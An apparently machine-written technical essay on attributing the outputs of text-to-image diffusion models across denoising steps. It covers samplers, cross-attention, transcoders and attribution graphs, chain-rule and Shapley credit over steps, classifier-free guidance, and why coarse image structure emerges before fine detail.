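# Attributing diffusion model outputs across denoising timesteps

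## How a diffusion model makes an image and what an attribution graph records

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise from a random array of numbers. The same network runs many times, and each run after the first starts from the partly denoised array produced by the one before. Attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of a model's input, and which of its internal operations, produced a given output. For language models, researchers have a fairly detailed tool called an attribution graph, which maps the computation inside a single run of the network. A diffusion model produces a picture over many runs, so a map of one run doesn't show how the prompt affected the others.

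### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a cat on a red couch", a text encoder, which is a separately pretrained network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. The first Stable Diffusion models, a widely studied family with public weights, use the CLIP encoder and leave it unchanged, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1* model card. Stable Diffusion 3 and the newer FLUX family combine CLIP with a second encoder, T5, according to *DiTailed* (2026). In both cases, the encoding mixes each token with its context, so the vector at "couch" contains some information about "red". A researcher who credits part of an image to the word "couch" is actually crediting that mixed vector.

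The text encoder runs once. The program then draws a starting latent from a normal distribution, independently of the prompt. A latent is a compressed representation of an image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to compress an image into a much smaller grid and reconstruct the image from it. They then ran the diffusion process on the grid, which takes far less computation than working on pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers in all.

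Then the loop begins. At each denoising step the network receives the current latent, the noise level and the prompt's vectors, and it outputs an estimate of the noise in the latent. A sampler, which is a short formula outside the network, uses that estimate to compute the next latent. Many of the experiments on Stable Diffusion use the sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced under the abbreviation DDIM. Its deterministic form fits on one line:

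$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent that enters the step and $z_{t-1}$ is the one that leaves it. The noise estimate $\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the network's output, where $\theta$ are the network's weights and $c$ are the prompt's vectors. The number $\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and sets how much clean signal the latent should contain at that point. It is close to 0 for pure noise and exactly 1 for a finished image. The formula assumes that a noisy latent equals $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times a clean one plus $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ times noise. Solving that equation for the clean part gives $\hat{x}_0$.

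This $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean image, and it exists at every step, including the first. Early estimates are blurry, roughly an average of all the clean images that could underlie the noisy input. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) found no visual clue to the final image in the first estimate for a Stable Diffusion picture of men walking among palm trees. At each step, the sampler mixes $\hat{x}_0$ with the estimated noise again, at a slightly lower noise level, and passes the mixture to the next step. A cat visible in the estimate at the tenth step may therefore move or change shape at the eleventh.

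After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. With deterministic DDIM, only the starting latent is random, so the same starting latent, prompt and settings give the same image. A researcher can therefore change one thing and attribute every difference in the image to that change. The older sampler from denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM) adds fresh noise at each step, so a fair comparison must also reuse that noise.

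Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use the same loop with a different formula, called "rectified flow". *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) defines a noisy latent as a straight-line mixture, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, of the clean latent $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$. The network estimates the difference $v = \epsilon - x_0$. To go from noise level $t$ to a lower level $t'$, a simple sampler computes $z_{t'} = z_t - (t-t')\,v$, and the running guess is $z_t - t\,v$.

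Models differ widely in how many steps they take. Training typically covers a thousand noise levels, but a DDIM sampler visits only some of them (the subscript $t-1$ above then means the next level visited). Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually takes about 50 steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [schnell]* model card gives one to four steps for that model, which was distilled from a slower one in an extra stage of training. One step of four covers much more of the denoising than one of fifty, so the second step in one model is not equivalent to the second step in the other.

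Papers also number time in opposite directions. Song and colleagues count down from $T$ at pure noise to 0 at the clean image, and Esser and colleagues count down from 1 to 0. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans's sampling procedure for guidance, discussed below, counts up from 1 at pure noise. From here on, "early" means high noise, near the start of generation, and "late" means low noise, near the end. "The first step" is the first run of the network.

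### How the prompt enters the network

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent's grid through several stages and then enlarges it again. Text enters through cross-attention layers placed along the way. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, such a layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the image positions, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Each image position compares its query with the key of every token, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of value vectors. A position where a cat is forming might give "cat" a large weight and take in mostly that token's value. Traffic runs one way. The image positions take information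 from the text, while the text vectors stay as the encoder made them.

Newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and treats each as a token. Esser and colleagues use patches of two by two cells, join the sequence of image patches to the sequence of text tokens, and apply a single attention operation, called joint attention, to both, with separate weights for the two kinds of token. *Seg4Diff* (2025) sorts its interactions into four kinds: image positions reading from the image or from text, and text tokens reading from text or from the image. The vector at "couch" therefore changes from layer to layer, partly because of the image. At the next denoising step, the text vectors start again from the encoder's output, and only the latent carries over.

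These transformers also receive the prompt as a single summary vector, which, together with the noise level, sets scaling factors inside every block. An attention map cannot show this vector's effect, because the effect does not pass through the attention weights.

Most models that run for many steps add classifier-free guidance on top. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning input, by blanking that input at random for some of the training examples. During generation the network runs twice at each step, and the sampler uses

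$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

in place of $\hat{\epsilon}$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance strength. Many papers and programs write the same thing as the unprompted estimate plus $s$ times the difference between the two estimates, with $s = 1+w$. At $s = 1$ guidance is off. At $s = 7.5$ the sampler counts whatever the prompt changes in the estimate seven and a half times over. FLUX.1 [schnell] does without this, and the example code on its model card runs four steps with guidance off.

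The difference between the two estimates measures what the prompt adds at one step, given the current latent. It doesn't capture the prompt's influence over earlier steps, because the run without the prompt receives the same latent. Once earlier steps have put a cat shape into that latent, both runs respond to the shape, and the subtraction removes what they share. The difference can then be close to zero even if the image would have had no cat without the prompt.

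### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To explain what happens inside a run, researchers need units that a person can interpret. Single neurons work poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as fur or the left edge of a couch.

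A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to reconstruct an activation from a small number of them. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an encoder matrix turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, a rule sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and a decoder matrix adds up the vectors of the remaining features to approximate the original activation. This identifies the features present at one place in the network, but not how one feature leads to another in a later layer, because the MLP sublayers between them (multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately) spread the first feature's direction over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

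A transcoder closes that gap by learning to predict the MLP sublayer's output from its input, using the same kind of sparse middle layer as an SAE. Each feature then has an input direction, which determines how strongly it fires, and an output vector, which it adds to the network's running state. With the transcoder in place of the MLP, researchers can calculate how an earlier feature influences a later one. Any part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict remains as an error term.

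### Attribution graphs in language models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs on transcoders of this general kind, with the difference that each feature could write to all later layers. One of their examples is an 18-layer language model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their graph for that output has four types of node: the features active on this prompt, the vectors of the prompt's tokens, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

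$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the linear connection between the two on this prompt. Edges carry a sign. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, basketball features push the output "basketball" up and "football" down. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the final threshold, so the graph divides that input completely among its sources.

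This bookkeeping works only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze part of the network. They hold the attention patterns (the weights that determine which position reads from which) and the normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt, so the remaining interactions between features are linear. As a result, the graph records what information moved from one position to another, but not why attention moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that its main role was to direct attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to such graphs. Leaving attention unexplained matters somewhat for image models, because attention patterns determine which prompt token each part of the picture draws on.

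A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The pruned graph is still a hypothesis, because the transcoder may compute the right outputs differently from the original network. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. In the acronym case, they reversed the sign of the activations of the "Digital" features, and the features that promote an answer starting with "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted. Reversing the "Analytics" features also weakened them. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. This is good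 evidence for the broad paths but weaker evidence for any single edge. The acronym interventions also kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they could not test the part of the computation that the graph leaves out.

### Two kinds of loop

A language model also runs repeatedly, once for each token it writes, and a graph covers one of those tokens. This repetition complicates attribution much less than it does in a diffusion model, because each run passes on a single readable token from a fixed vocabulary, and that token keeps its position as later ones are added. A graph for the tenth word of an answer has separate nodes at the positions of the previous nine. If an edge leads back to the fourth word, a researcher can make a second graph with that word as its target and join the two graphs there, at a point with a plain meaning.

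Between denoising steps, a diffusion model passes on a latent made of thousands of continuous numbers, all of which the next step rewrites. In the early steps, most of these numbers are still noise. No part of the latent is labelled "cat". By the middle of generation, it combines the effects of every earlier reading of the prompt with the starting noise and what the network has learned about how couches look. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapt attribution graphs to FLUX.1 [schnell] in *DifFRACT*, and state that each graph explains one feature at one denoising step, "not a whole image". Such a graph treats the incoming latent as an input, just like the prompt, even though after the first step the prompt has already helped shape that latent. For the cat on the red couch, we therefore need to find out which prompt word, acting at which step, made the image what it is.

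## Why the graph of one step does not explain the final image

A graph of one step takes the incoming latent as given. How much this leaves out depends on the rest of the trajectory (the sequence of latents from pure noise to the finished image).

### The chain rule over a whole trajectory

Let $x_0$ be the starting noise, $x_k$ the latent after $k$ steps and $x_N$ the finished latent. (This reverses the numbering in the DDIM formula, where the subscript 0 marked the clean image.) With $c$ for the prompt's vectors, generation is

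$$x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k, c), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

The function $F_k$ contains everything that happens in one step: the run of the network, or both runs if guidance is on, and then the sampler's formula. A small change in the prompt alters $x_{k+1}$ by

$$\frac{dx_{k+1}}{dc} = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{dx_k}{dc}$$

The term $\partial F_k/\partial c$ is the direct effect of the prompt at this step, with the incoming latent held fixed. The other term is the carried effect, which the prompt had at earlier steps and which now reaches the network through the latent. The starting noise doesn't depend on the prompt, so $dx_0/dc = 0$. Substituting the formula into itself, from the last step back to the first, gives

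$$\frac{dx_N}{dc} = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_{N-1}\,J_{N-2}\cdots J_{k+1}\;B_k, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial c}, \quad J_j = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_j}$$

The sum has one term per step. Each term is the direct effect $B_k$ at that step, multiplied by the Jacobians $J$ of all later steps. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how each number in the outgoing latent changes with each number in the incoming one. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent has 16,384 numbers, so each Jacobian has about 268 million entries. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of sum for the network's weights and notes that the prompt's vectors can be treated in the same way.

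For a rectified-flow model such as FLUX, a step of size $h$ computes $x_{k+1} = x_k - h\,v(x_k, c)$, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix minus $h\,\partial v/\partial x_k$. The identity term copies the old latent forward, so whatever an early step put into the latent stays there unless the network responds to it in later steps.

Later steps can respond strongly to a small disturbance. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) separates this response into a part that shrinks all small disturbances equally and a part that amplifies disturbances in certain directions. The amplifying part runs through the network's estimate of the clean image. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) reports that random disturbances of the starting point left finished images nearly identical, while disturbances along the most sensitive directions changed the front or side of a car. Both papers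 study changes to the starting noise, not the prompt, but a change that the prompt makes at an early step passes through the later Jacobians in the same way, so its direct effect may shrink or grow before the final image.

A graph of step $k$ breaks down one direct effect into features and connections. It contains neither the carried effect $dx_k/dc$ nor the Jacobians of the later steps. The graphs that Mazur and colleagues built have separate input nodes for the patches of the noisy latent and the tokens of the prompt. Each path starts from one of these inputs or from an error term, never from an earlier step. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also measures only a direct effect, in models that write text by denoising. It compares a step with the prompt present to the same step with the prompt masked, while keeping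 the partly written text fixed.

### A three-step example

Take a model with three steps in which the latent is a single number, say the amount of "cat" in the picture:

$$x_1 = 0.5\,x_0 + 0.8\,c, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.2\,c, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + 0.02\,c$$

Let the starting noise be $x_0 = 0.4$ and the prompt $c = 1$. Then $x_1 = 1.0$, $x_2 = 1.1$ and $x_3 = 1.12$. A graph of the last step has two sources, and it attributes 1.10 of $x_3$ to the latent and 0.02, or 1.8%, to the prompt.

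The chain rule gives a very different total:

| Source | Direct effect | Later Jacobians | Contribution to $x_3$ | Share of 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt at step 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.72 | 64.3% |
| Prompt at step 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 17.9% |
| Prompt at step 3 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 | 1.8% |
| Starting noise | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 1 | 0.18 | 16.1% |

Over the whole chain, the prompt accounts for 0.94 of 1.12, or 83.9%, and 0.72 of that 0.94 entered at the first step. The last step's graph correctly shows the prompt's share of that step as 1.8%, but this is not the prompt's share of the final image.

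In graphs of all three steps, the prompt would account for 80% of $x_1$, 18% of $x_2$ and 1.8% of $x_3$. Mazur and colleagues measured a similar fall in the text's share in real graphs. We can't tell from this fall alone where the content of the late latent came from. Suppose the first step were $x_1 = 2.5\,x_0$ instead, with no contribution from the prompt. The latents would still be 1.0, 1.1 and 1.12, and the graphs of the second and third steps would be the same as before. But the prompt would have contributed 0.22 of the 1.12 in $x_3$, or 19.6%.

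*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) calls a similar mistake with language models the "self-attribution fallacy". A researcher finds most of the attribution on text the model had just written and concludes that the prompt didn't matter. In Nguyen's test on 120 factual questions, the model's earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution for the next token, and the question received 25%. The model wrote those earlier tokens in response to the question, so part of their 29% may be due to the question.

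In the three-step example, the graphs are easy to join. The last graph assigns 1.10 to the latent $x_2$, the second graph divides $x_2$ between the prompt and $x_1$, and so on back to the noise. With a real model, the target in the previous step would have to be a particular combination of thousands of latent numbers, and the graph would have to reach that step's output. The graphs of FLUX.1 [schnell] don't reach that far, because Mazur and colleagues' transcoders cover only the first 16 of its 57 blocks.

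The symbol $c$ also stands for many vectors in a real prompt, and some of them don't belong to any word. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) examines a model built so that its computation divides exactly among its inputs. For one prompt, the 70 padding tokens that fill the prompt's unused length accounted for roughly 45% of the computation credited to the text, and the end-of-sequence token contributed much more than the words did. The share credited to the whole prompt therefore can't be read as the share for a word such as "cat".

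### When the steps interact

In the example above, the contributions simply add up. Real networks are nonlinear, and a derivative describes only small changes, whereas a researcher usually wants to know what would have happened with a different prompt. A more direct method is to swap the prompt at one step at a time. Start with a run that uses a neutral prompt throughout, say "a red couch", then put "a cat on a red couch" in at the first step, then at the first two steps, and so on until every step has it. If $V(S)$ measures the amount of cat in the final image when the steps in the set $S$ receive the cat prompt, then

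$$V(\{1,\dots,N\}) - V(\varnothing) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big[\,V(\{1,\dots,k\}) - V(\{1,\dots,k-1\})\,\Big]$$

The differences always sum exactly to the total change, no matter how nonlinear the model is, because the intermediate terms cancel. But the researcher could just as well have started from the last step and worked back, which might have given different shares.

Two steps are enough to show this. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if the prompt names the concept at that step and 0 otherwise. In one model, the concept appears if the prompt names it at either step, so the result is $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$. In another, the concept appears only if the prompt names it at both steps, so the result is $c_1 c_2$.

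| | Either step suffices | Both steps necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Result with the concept at neither step | 0 | 0 |
| Result with it at step 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Result with it at step 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Result with it at both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for steps 1 and 2, swapping step 1 first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Credit for steps 1 and 2, swapping step 2 first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average over the two orders | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
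| Derivatives at the full prompt | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

When either of two steps is enough on its own, the one swapped first gets all the credit, and neither order is more correct than the other. Swapping from the first step onward follows the order of generation, but it assumes that a later step should get credit only for what the earlier ones left undone.

The last row of the table shows that the chain rule fails here too. The actual change is 1 in both models. Where either step suffices, the prompt's total credit from the derivatives is 0, because the result is already at its maximum and a slightly weaker prompt at one step changes nothing. Where both steps are necessary, the total credit is 2.

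Averaging the credit over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It removes the arbitrary choice of order, and the credits still sum to the total change. However, it gives each step one half both in the model where either step suffices and in the model where both are necessary. The two models differ in their interaction, which is the joint result minus what each step achieves alone: $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ in the first and $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$ in the second. With two players, the ordinary Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) treats the same problem for classifiers that take an image and a text, and keeps the interaction as a separate number. There is good reason to do the same when dividing credit among denoising steps.

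Exact Shapley values require generating an image for every subset of steps from the same starting noise, which means 16 images for a four-step model and about a quadrillion for fifty steps. For fifty steps, a researcher can instead sample random orders, which takes 49 new images per order, or group the steps into five blocks of ten, which takes 32 images but does not separate the effects of steps within a block. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes the same difficulty in dividing credit among the people who contributed training data. There, each subset requires retraining the model, which is feasible only with few contributors.

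### Enough, necessary, or still able to change the result

Part of the difficulty is that "when does the prompt take effect?" can mean several things. For a given step $k$, a researcher might ask:

- Is the prompt at this step alone enough? The test is to name the concept at step $k$ only, and look at $V(\{k\})$.
- Is it needed at this step? The test is to name the concept everywhere except at step $k$.
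- Is the prompt still able to change the result from here on? The test is to change the prompt at step $k$ and keep the new prompt until the end.

If naming a concept at either of two steps is enough to produce it, the prompt at step 2 is sufficient but not necessary. Its effect then depends on step 1. Naming the concept at step 2 adds it if step 1 didn't name it, but dropping it at step 2 has no effect if step 1 did. If the concept must be named at both steps, the prompt at step 2 is necessary but not sufficient, and it can change the result only if step 1 named the concept. So "still able to change the result" has at least two meanings, since a late change to the prompt might add a concept or remove one. Experiments test these by inserting or deleting part of the prompt partway through generation.

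The number of steps also matters. In a fifty-step run, it's quite possible that no single step is enough or needed, while the first ten together are both. In a four-step model, one step does as much denoising as many steps in the longer run, so the same test could find that the first step is needed.

We can't answer any of these questions from an attribution graph of one step, because they all concern the finished image. Nguyen similarly distinguishes three tasks for diffusion language models: explaining an intermediate state from the prompt and earlier states, finding the denoising stage most responsible for an answer, and tracing the final answer to words in the prompt. To test a stage, Nguyen proposes removing or disturbing it and then running the chain to the end. Later steps may undo the effect of this intervention, so an unchanged image doesn't prove that the intervention had no effect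 at the step where it was made.

### How guidance carries the prompt into the unprompted run

Classifier-free guidance gives the prompt another way to affect the image. In the run without the prompt, the prompt's direct effect is zero by construction, but the output still depends on it through the latent that both runs share.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, proved a formula for this influence while studying why some prompts make a model reproduce a training image almost exactly. Let $\Delta_k$ be the clean-image estimate with the prompt minus the estimate without it, both from the latent $x_k$, and let $s$ be the guidance scale. The DDIM update is a weighted sum of the current latent and the clean-image estimate, with a weight $\eta_k$ on the estimate. Kim and colleagues compare the guided update, which produces $x_{k+1}$, with an update that ignores the prompt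 at this one step and produces $x_{k+1}^{\varnothing}$. The two latents differ by $s\,\eta_k\,\Delta_k$. If $U$ is the function that gives the unprompted clean-image estimate at the next step, then

$$U(x_{k+1}) - U(x_{k+1}^{\varnothing}) = s\,\eta_k \int_0^1 U'\big(x_{k+1}^{\varnothing} + r\,s\,\eta_k\,\Delta_k\big)\,\Delta_k\;dr$$

where $U'$ is the Jacobian of $U$ and $r$ runs along the straight line between the two latents. In words, the prompt shifts the latent, and the unprompted run responds to the shift according to its sensitivity along the way. It follows that the change is no larger than $s\,\eta_k$ times the size of $\Delta_k$ times the greatest sensitivity on that line.

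The theorem assumes only that $U$ is continuously differentiable near the line. This holds whenever the network is an ideal denoiser, meaning that it outputs the exact average of all clean images compatible with its input. Other results in the paper also require the network to be an ideal denoiser and its estimates to stay within a fixed bound.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 DDIM steps and a guidance scale of 7.5 on 446 pairs of training images and prompts, using 20 random seeds for each pair. They calculated the integral numerically and compared its size with the actual change in the next unprompted estimate. The two were nearly equal for most points. Since the formula is an exact identity, this mainly confirms the numerical calculation. More informatively, larger changes tended to occur in runs whose final image was closer to the training image.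 This is a correlation, and the prompts came from a collection assembled to study memorisation. The comparison also covers one step at a time. Both updates start from the same $x_k$, which already contains the effects of all earlier guided steps, so the measured change is only part of the carried effect.

The same paper explains why a small difference between the two runs is hard to interpret. In a simplified model, each run assigns a probability to the training image, and both use the same evidence from the latent, but the prompted run starts with a higher prior probability. If the priors are 50% and 0.1%, the probabilities initially differ by about 50 percentage points. As evidence builds up, the gap widens to about 94 points and then closes as both probabilities approach 100%. Late in generation it could be under one point, even though the priors haven't changed. The difference can also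 be small because neither run favours the training image. In measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average difference between the two estimates peaked early and then declined gradually, both for prompts that reproduced their training image and for those that didn't.

Guidance also weights the two effects differently. At a scale of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the prompted run's output by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted run's output. A direct effect appears only in the prompted run, so guidance multiplies it by 7.5. If both runs respond equally to a cat shape in the latent, guidance multiplies that response by 7.5 − 6.5 = 1. For a model with guidance, the graphs by Mazur and colleagues explain only the prompted run, so they omit this subtraction.

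### Differentiating through the sampler

In principle, a computer can calculate the chain-rule sum by backpropagation, the standard method for finding how an output depends on earlier quantities. Backpropagation works backwards from the final image and, in its plain form, needs the intermediate activations of every step, so memory grows with the number of steps. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), fine-tuning a video model took 56 GB of peak memory when backpropagating through only the last step and 75 GB through the last four. If memory kept growing at that rate, fifty steps would take roughly 370 GB.

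Some methods save memory, but most of them take more time. Dou and colleagues measured two, AdjointDPM and DOODL, on a latent image model. On one A100 graphics processor, a single gradient with respect to the starting latent took 15.9 GB and 17 seconds with AdjointDPM, and 18.6 GB and 27 seconds with DOODL. That is practical for a few images but slow for thousands. Dou and colleagues also found that, in plain backpropagation, the size of the gradient for the network's weights increased sharply with the number of steps. Very large derivatives are a poor basis for attribution because they may be accurate only for tiny changes.

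Many fine-tuning methods cut the chain and backpropagate through only the last few steps. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) says the full chain has a "prohibitive memory cost at scale" and notes that truncating it gives all earlier steps a gradient of zero. This is a serious loss for attribution. In the three-step example, cutting the chain before the last step leaves 0.02, the same as in the last graph, and keeping two steps leaves 0.22. Both cuts remove the 0.72 from the first step.

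Dou and colleagues propose a different shortcut, which keeps the direct effect at every step but ignores how the network responds to it later. It used 10.3 GB of memory and took 1.9 seconds in the same test. Applied to the three-step example, it would credit the prompt with 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.02 instead of 0.94. The shortcut often improved images more than full backpropagation did, but an approximate gradient that improves images can still divide credit among the steps wrongly. Dou and colleagues' bound on the error assumes the later responses are weak.

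Recent interpretability methods avoid the long chain in other ways. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) look for directions in a word's vector that change how the model draws the concept. They backpropagate from a clean-image estimate to the word's vector through one run of the network, with the noisy latent fixed. For large models they use only the first and noisiest step, so the gradients measure a direct effect at that step. They consider gradients at every step too computationally demanding and expect the prompt to matter mostly at the beginning.

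In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) use a prediction in place of the later steps. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at step 6, 13 or 21 of 28. Backpropagating from an answer to the activations gives an estimate of which components contributed to an attribute such as colour. A component could score highly only because its activity correlates with the attribute in the training examples, so they also intervened on the top-ranked components and found that the attribute changed in the generated images. The scores rank components at a chosen step and don't divide the prompt's influence among steps.

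Other researchers differentiate through whole trajectories, but with respect to inputs other than the text prompt. *Causality–Δ* (2026) studies dependencies in generated samples by perturbing the starting noise, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates how a finished sample would shift if the distribution the model approximates changed. No attribution method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to differentiate through the whole trajectory with respect to a text prompt and report each step's contribution.

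The calculation is fairly simple. A researcher can give every step its own copy of the prompt's vectors and backpropagate once from a score for the final image, such as a classifier's confidence that it contains a cat. The gradient for each copy is that step's term in the sum. For a single planned change to the prompt, the researcher can instead use forward differentiation, which carries the effect of the change along with the latent and so doesn't need to store earlier activations. Separating the steps with forward differentiation takes 10 derivative calculations for a four-step model and 1,275 for a fifty-step model. In a four-step model such as FLUX.1 [schnell], memory is therefore a smaller obstacle than nonlinearity. The terms would still be derivatives at one particular prompt, with the errors that the two-step models show.

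## Theory: why large structures are decided before small ones

The chain rule allows the prompt's largest contribution to come at any step. Two theories predict when particular parts of an image take shape, and both start from the noise rather than the network. One is about spatial frequencies, which separate broad shapes from fine texture, and the other is about choices between alternatives, such as a cat or a dog.

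Both are easiest to state with a single measure of noise, $s$, which in this section means the noise strength relative to the signal (not the guidance scale). A clean value $x_0$ then becomes $x_0 + s\epsilon$. For the DDIM formula, $s = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, and for rectified flow, $s = t/(1-t)$.

### Broad shapes emerge from the noise first

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form its large areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves form edges and texture. In natural photographs, the waves' power falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^2$, but the noise in a standard diffusion model is equally strong at every frequency. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, used these two facts to explain why diffusion models work from coarse to fine. As noise increases, it hides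 the weak high frequencies first and the lowest ones last. Generation reverses this order, so the broad shapes appear first.

The signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency makes this exact. In the notation used here, the formula that Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, give is

$$\text{SNR}(f) = \frac{\alpha_t\,C_f}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{C_f}{s^2}$$

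where $C_f$ is the variance of clean images at frequency $f$. Suppose that $C_f = K f^{-\beta}$ and that we call a frequency recoverable once its ratio reaches 1. The highest recoverable frequency is then

$$f_{\max} = \left(\frac{K}{s^2}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Halving the noise doubles $f_{\max}$ when $\beta = 2$ and raises it by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta = 3$. The threshold of 1 is a convention, and each frequency emerges gradually.

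Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, derived a version for rectified flow with an explicit tolerance $\delta$. A frequency with power $P$ counts as noise for as long as the ideal network's output there differs from pure noise by at most $\delta$ in mean squared error. This holds until $t$ falls to

$$t_f = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\delta / \big(P\,(1+P-\delta)\big)}}$$

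With $\delta = 0.01$, a frequency of power 1 emerges at $t = 0.93$ and one of power 0.01 at $t = 0.5$. The derivation assumes that frequencies are independent and Gaussian, which is not true of real images. Most text-to-image models work on latents rather than pixels, but Xiao and colleagues found that power declines with frequency in a similar way in the latents of modern image and video models.

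A test of the idea on FLUX.1-dev ran the early steps on a smaller grid and added the missing high frequencies, as fresh noise, partway through. Generation became 1.66 times faster. A score for overall image quality fell from 1.095 to 1.049, and GenEval, which tests whether the picture matches the prompt, fell from 0.698 to 0.654. These small drops suggest that the early steps mostly don't need fine detail.

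The direct effect of the prompt follows a similar pattern. *FreSca (2025)* examined SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and separated the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise estimates into frequencies. Early in generation the difference is mostly low-frequency, and later it spreads across the whole range. Removing its high frequencies throughout generation did little harm to the overall structure of the image.

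### Whether the order is necessary

If large structures are decided first because the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, changing how the noise is distributed across frequencies should change the order. Falck and colleagues trained models with noise proportional to the images' variance at each frequency, so that at each step all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio. These models, called EqualSNR, generate broad shapes and fine detail simultaneously.

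Image quality suffered on only one of three datasets. Falck and colleagues measured it with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. They used 1,000 steps and tried two noise schedules for each method. With the better schedule for each, EqualSNR scored 13.63 against 13.85 for standard diffusion on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 19.80 against 20.09 on churches, and 8.56 against 6.59 on faces. EqualSNR also reproduced high frequencies more faithfully. A simple classifier using only the highest frequencies could tell standard diffusion's images from real ones about 62% to 65% of the time, but did little better than chance on EqualSNR's images.

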